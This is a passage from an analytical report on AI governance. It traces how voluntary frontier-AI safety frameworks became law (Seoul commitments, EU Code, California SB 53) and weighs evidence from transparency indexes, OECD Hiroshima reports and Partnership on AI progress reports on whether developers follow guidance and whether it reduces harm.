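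The declaration covers more subjects than the Joint Commitment. Governments and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose models' known risks and to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than the PAI list for closed development.

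The promises have no deadlines or penalties, and some are heavily qualified. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could perhaps continue to do so. The most useful promise may be to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This requires little of a company in a country with no such standards, but a signatory would find it awkward to ignore new ones.

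### How the safety framework became law

Publishing a safety framework, like the one that signatories of the EU Code write, has moved almost all the way from advice to law. Anthropic published one in September 2023. The PAI Guidance came out a month later, but it only recommends that providers explain their internal governance to the public.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A joint promise by 16 companies to publish frameworks |
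| July 2025 | EU Code | A regulator that receives the framework |
| January 2026 | SB 53 in force | A legal duty to publish the framework and follow it |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 signed | An annual independent audit of safety practices |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federal minimum requirements for the contents |

The first step in the table, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came from a summit of governments and companies. Less than two years later, the largest developers in California could be fined for breaking a similar promise.

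Each step made frameworks harder to ignore, but none of the steps taken so far did much to specify how strict a framework has to be. Under SB 53, a company mainly has to keep the promises it wrote for itself. A company that promises six weeks of outside testing and allows two has probably broken the law, but it probably hasn't if it promised only "sufficient" testing. A careful lawyer would therefore advise companies to promise less, and the law could make frameworks vaguer than they were when nobody could enforce them.

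Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem. However, the Act's licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an auditor has no obvious way to weigh faster medical research against, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of a major attack.

### Does guidance prepare the ground for law or delay it?

The history of safety frameworks supports the view that voluntary guidance makes later legislation easier. Several large developers had already published frameworks by the time California's legislators wrote SB 53, so those developers couldn't easily argue that publishing one was impossible or ruinously expensive. Legislators could also read the frameworks and see what was missing. The Joint Commitment says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

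The opposing argument is that a pledge gives politicians a reason to wait. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Companies can also make voluntary promises while fighting similar laws. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols from developers of the largest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments but opposed the bill. The governor vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

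This is weaker evidence of delay than it looks. SB 1047 went well beyond the Seoul commitments, so a company could consistently support the commitments and oppose the bill. The governor objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by use. Nobody can know what California would have done without the commitments.

Whether voluntary guidance delays legislation probably depends a lot on which comes first. In the EU, legislators passed the AI Act and the Code then filled in the details, so the Code could hardly have delayed the law. In the US, the companies have made a pledge with no federal law behind it. The risk of delay is therefore greatest there, especially if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing their duties. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace those duties.

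Most of the guidance that has become law in the US concerns catastrophes. A developer could obey SB 53 while paying its data workers less than a living wage, although Partnership on AI has advised against that since 2023.

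## Do developers follow the guidance, and does it reduce harm?

Developers clearly follow some of the guidance, but most of the evidence concerns what they publish rather than what they do. There is little evidence that guidance causes good practice, and almost none that it reduces harm.

Developers could follow the guidance without reducing harm. Suppose a provider follows Guideline 10 by telling recruitment firms that its model associates engineering with men. The firms might ignore the warning. The guideline has helped job applicants only if the provider wouldn't have given the warning without the guidance and the firms' CV screeners become fairer as a result.

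### Partnership on AI's progress reports

In 2025, Pratt and Tanjaya carried out Partnership on AI's first check on the period after a model's release. They found little evidence that providers shared usage data, though Anthropic was an early exception. Providers that controlled access to their models generally monitored for abuse but rarely published summaries of what they found. Users could send feedback by email or through forms, but providers disclosed little about what happened next. Academics and campaign groups led much of the research on how AI affects jobs and the environment.

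The two authors repeated the exercise for Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). They split the four documentation practices into 19 processes and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The 13 providers are Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

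| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Research on societal impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| User feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Partnership on AI's summary has two versions of this table, which differ on usage information for the rest of the field. "Limited" seems more likely to be correct, since other providers often lag behind the leaders, according to the accompanying text.

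The ratings measure progress between 2025 and 2026, so a provider that started from nothing could make significant progress and still publish very little.

Information about how people use models improved most. Anthropic used to be almost the only provider publishing it, but OpenAI's Signals project now offers downloadable, de-identified data on ChatGPT use, updated quarterly. Providers have also begun to warn about risks to entry-level workers. According to Partnership on AI, the public has more information than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs.

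Reporting still has large gaps. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside these companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Some providers voluntarily report security incidents, but they often overlook broader harms to users and society. Providers still measure environmental effects in different ways.

None of the 13 providers has published research on the abuse of data workers or on how it sources their labour. This gap is striking because Guideline 17 has some of the firmest baselines in the PAI Guidance. Outsiders probably couldn't tell whether a provider pays all of its data workers above the living wage or none of them.

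### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of academics has scored developers' transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its main model, with one point for each "yes". Of these questions, 34 concern the data, labour and computing used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

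The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. They compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

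The final average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

### Did transparency really fall?

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Much of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index.

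Only nine of the 13 companies were in the 2024 edition. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the other nine fell by about six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, which is roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. Some companies' scores changed much more. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer gained a lot.

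The questions changed even more than the companies. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some became stricter. For example, any clear description of several capabilities earned a company a point in 2024, but in 2025 the company had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore publish the same documents in both years and lose the point in 2025.

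Harder questions could explain the whole six-point fall. The evidence is better that particular disclosures have declined. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still among the top three. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Some companies are clearly less willing to take part, and a few disclose less than they did, but the index can't establish that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

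There doesn't appear to be a 2026 edition yet. One with the same questions would make a much better comparison, and it could also test Wan and colleagues' prediction that companies will reveal more about training data because the EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of it.

### What companies say under the Hiroshima framework

Under the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, companies describe themselves by answering questions on seven themes. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) presents a preliminary analysis based on 20 organisations. The reports varied in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a 10-page report from the Japanese company ABEJA and a 23-page report from Amazon.

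Free-text answers are hard to compare, so the OECD added tick boxes to several questions in version 2.0, which it launched in May 2026 (*Inside AI risk management*). The new version also has questions about AI agents. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy them:

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
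|---|---|---|
| Identifies risks from agents' abilities | 20 | 77% |
| Covers agents in risk management over the whole lifecycle | 16 | 62% |
| Assesses the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for personal agents, which act through a user's accounts.

These figures are shares of organisations that say they do something. According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. Participation is voluntary, and participants can have their names and logos displayed on the OECD's site, so careful companies and those that want good publicity are probably overrepresented. Some of the 31 organisations only use AI, so 77% isn't an estimate for model providers.

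The reports still have some value. If organisations simply claimed to do everything, far more than eight would have described whole-system assessments. A false public answer could also embarrass a company later or help a customer or regulator accuse it of deception.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, starting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate the companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing that counted towards that commitment.

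This is a closer test of compliance than the transparency index because the companies had agreed to the commitments. But not all of them had agreed to publish proof of everything they did, so a low score can mean a broken promise or just a lack of public evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies' grades fell from the previous winter, and only Meta's rose. The institute says that even the leading companies are retreating from earlier commitments.

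The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its grades are worth checking against the evidence behind them. Its ranking also differs from the transparency index's, where OpenAI scored only three points more than DeepSeek. Much of the difference probably comes from what each index measures, since DeepSeek publishes its weights and more about its training hardware but very little about safety.

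### Who tests for effects on society?

Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers report with what others find. They examined 186 reports that developers published at model release and 183 sources of post-release evaluations, and interviewed developers.

Developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and the environment had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders can assess bias fairly well because they can test a finished model for it. They can't do the same for workers' pay, training data and energy use, since only the developer or its suppliers have the records. In the interviews, developers said that such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped to sell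 the product or a regulator required them.

### What outsiders can see at each stage

The transparency index and the 2026 progress report together give a rough picture of each stage. The figures out of 13 come from the index.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | What they mostly can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 8 of 13 companies describe how they protect model weights | 8 of 13 reveal nothing about the size or make-up of their training data |
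| Pre-deployment | 12 of 13 publish capability tests | Only 4 of 13 publish results of risk tests at release |
| Post-deployment | All 13 publish which uses they allow and forbid | None gives detailed figures for how much people use its main model |
| Societal impact | Some providers publish evidence on how people use AI at work | 10 of 13 publish none of the main environmental figures for training |

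Outsiders learn the most about a model at release, when companies publish documents that customers need or that protect the company in a dispute. They learn much less about what went into the model and how it affected people afterwards.

Even the test results that companies publish at release are hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM share the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. No company reveals how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, so readers can't tell how many the model had already seen. None of these studies measures how companies decide whether to continue a training run.

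### Why disclosure is an imperfect guide to practice

Companies may do more than they disclose. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 had published nothing useful about protecting their model weights, but they probably did protect them, since the weights are among their most valuable property. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, partly because the researchers asked them to. The sets of companies differ, but some of the apparent improvement comes from companies revealing what they already did.

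Researchers can also miss what companies have published. For each company, the index's AI agent found information that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 of the 100 questions. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. The more open companies may have been more willing to take part, but knowing where to find their own documents surely helps companies too.

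Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. A developer in the index can earn a point by saying it lacks some information and naming the party that has it. This is fair to a company that rents its computers, but it means a point doesn't always represent a fact about the model. IBM scored 80% for usage data and Writer scored 100%, yet both say they lack key information from the businesses that use their models. A reader who saw only the scores would think the two companies knew much more about usage than they do.

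A company can likewise describe a practice accurately and carry it out badly. It earns the same credit for saying that outside experts tested its model whether they had six weeks or two days. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for risks that could threaten humanity. A single score combining the two would have partly hidden the weakness in existential safety.

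The gap between companies' practices and their scores on public indexes may widen. Partnership on AI says that companies increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. A company that shared information only with a regulator would score lower on public indexes, even if its practices had improved.

Measuring practice directly requires access to records, such as payroll data for guideline 17, test logs for guideline 6, or a list of complaints and replies for guideline 19. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest, but they cover only a few risks at one company. Nobody appears to have audited a provider against all 22 guidelines.

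### Do developers act because of the guidance?

Developers may do what guidance recommends for other reasons. The companies in the index that had signed at least part of the EU Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues don't think the Code caused this gap, because it came out midway through their work. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points.

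Customers may influence developers more than guidance does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that also offer their own consumer apps. A bank that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it probably has more reason than a consumer app user to ask about training data before it buys.

Some evidence suggests that specific requests can change what companies publish. After the index's researchers sent out their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 answers each. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU Code, to its safety framework, which Wan and colleagues treat as a sign of the Code's influence.

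The evidence for the PAI Guidance is weaker. Partnership on AI notes that a NIST report cited its 2025 progress report, but that citation doesn't show that the guidance influenced any developer. Anthropic is a leader in sharing usage data. It may have built Clio because of the guidance, which one of its employees helped draft, or because it wanted to find spammers and understand its customers.

Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking a practice that few other documents recommend, such as the pre-systems card. If five providers started publishing plans under that name, Partnership on AI's guidance would be the most likely cause. The use of red teaming is almost no evidence of the guidance's influence, because companies did it before 2023 and several other documents recommend it. With the companies' permission, researchers could also read internal emails and minutes to see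 who proposed a practice, when, and which document they cited.

An experiment would be a stronger test. Partnership on AI could offer 12 providers practical help with one guideline, giving it to six chosen at random this year and the other six next year. If the first six improved sooner, the help probably caused it. With so few providers, the experiment would detect only a large effect. It would also test guidance plus help, not guidance alone.

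### Does harm fall?

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025. Many more people use AI each year, so incidents could rise even if each use became safer. The record number therefore doesn't show that guidance has failed.

Better reporting can also make the number of reported incidents rise while harm falls, so a successful guideline could appear to have failed. Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year and people report 30% of them. The next year there are only 80, but providers have set up the reporting channels recommended in guideline 13, and people report 60%. Reports rise from 30 to 48, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

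Stanford HAI also says that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time doesn't exist. It cites research in which improving one of these qualities made another worse, such as better privacy reducing fairness. A provider that follows one guideline could therefore move harm from one group to another, so researchers would have to measure harm to both groups.

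Evidence from surgery suggests that high reported compliance with guidance may not reduce harm. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that had introduced a safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 Ontario hospitals that reported using such checklists in nearly all operations. The death rate there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The checklist may have worked better where staff had more help with it, or the hospitals may have ticked boxes without changing much else. Either could easily happen with AI guidance.

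Researchers could run a similar test of guideline 10 with 800 recruitment firms whose CV screeners use the same model. All the firms would get the usual documentation, including a warning about the bias, because it would be wrong to hide a known fault. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get a detailed test procedure and help from an engineer. A year later, auditors would send each screener pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. If 30% of screeners showed a clear bias at firms with only the usual documentation, and 20% did at the other firms, the study would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Unlike a documentation score, it would also measure an outcome that matters to applicants.

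This method won't work for catastrophes. If guidance cut the yearly chance of a major attack from 2% to 1%, the expected gap between attacks would grow from 50 years to 100, and nobody could confirm that by waiting. Researchers would have to measure something earlier, such as how often skilled testers get past a model's safeguards before and after a provider adopts a practice. Even then, they would be assuming that fewer successful tests mean fewer real attacks, which is plausible, but attackers could switch to another model.

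### Partnership on AI's conflict of interest

Partnership on AI gets more than half of its revenue from companies, and several of the providers it measures are partners. The biggest worry is probably that staff might choose measures that suit partners, not that they would invent a result. Two such choices are rating progress instead of current performance and dividing companies in the summary into leaders and "the rest of the field", which avoids singling out the companies that lag.

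Partnership on AI, however, calls the public evidence "scattered and incomplete" and says voluntary sharing has left the public without basic facts about harm. These criticisms suggest that it isn't only trying to please companies.

Partnership on AI doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. Its rules on donations and board seats offer some general protection. It could do more by publishing each company's score with the supporting evidence, and by asking researchers with no corporate funding to rescore a sample.

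Academics who assess developers also have ties to industry and policymaking. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the EU Code. Wan and colleagues disclose both facts and publish each company's scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

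The same conflict will affect a larger project, the Global AI Progress Hub, which Partnership on AI (2026) announced in July 2026. Organisations from different sectors can use it to record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, how far they have got, and what effect it has had. The hub will also track promises made at international summits. Public access should begin in spring 2027.

An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess the records. Partnership on AI calls this an "independent assessment" and says people from many sectors will guide its methods. Partners are helping to pay for the work. Consulting people from many sectors may improve the questions, but it doesn't make the assessor financially independent of the companies it assesses.

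Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI's chief executive, said the field has enough principles but lacks proof. The hub could supply some if its staff check what organisations submit, but the announcement doesn't explain how they would check submissions. Without checks, the hub would have the same weakness as the Hiroshima reports. Partnership on AI names two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI run by the think tank New America, and neither trains frontier models.

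The hub would be most useful if each entry recorded when a practice began, why the organisation adopted it and what the situation was before. A provider that set up a complaints channel in March could enter the number of complaints before and after, how many it upheld and what it changed. Researchers could then compare it with providers that set up a similar channel later or not at all.
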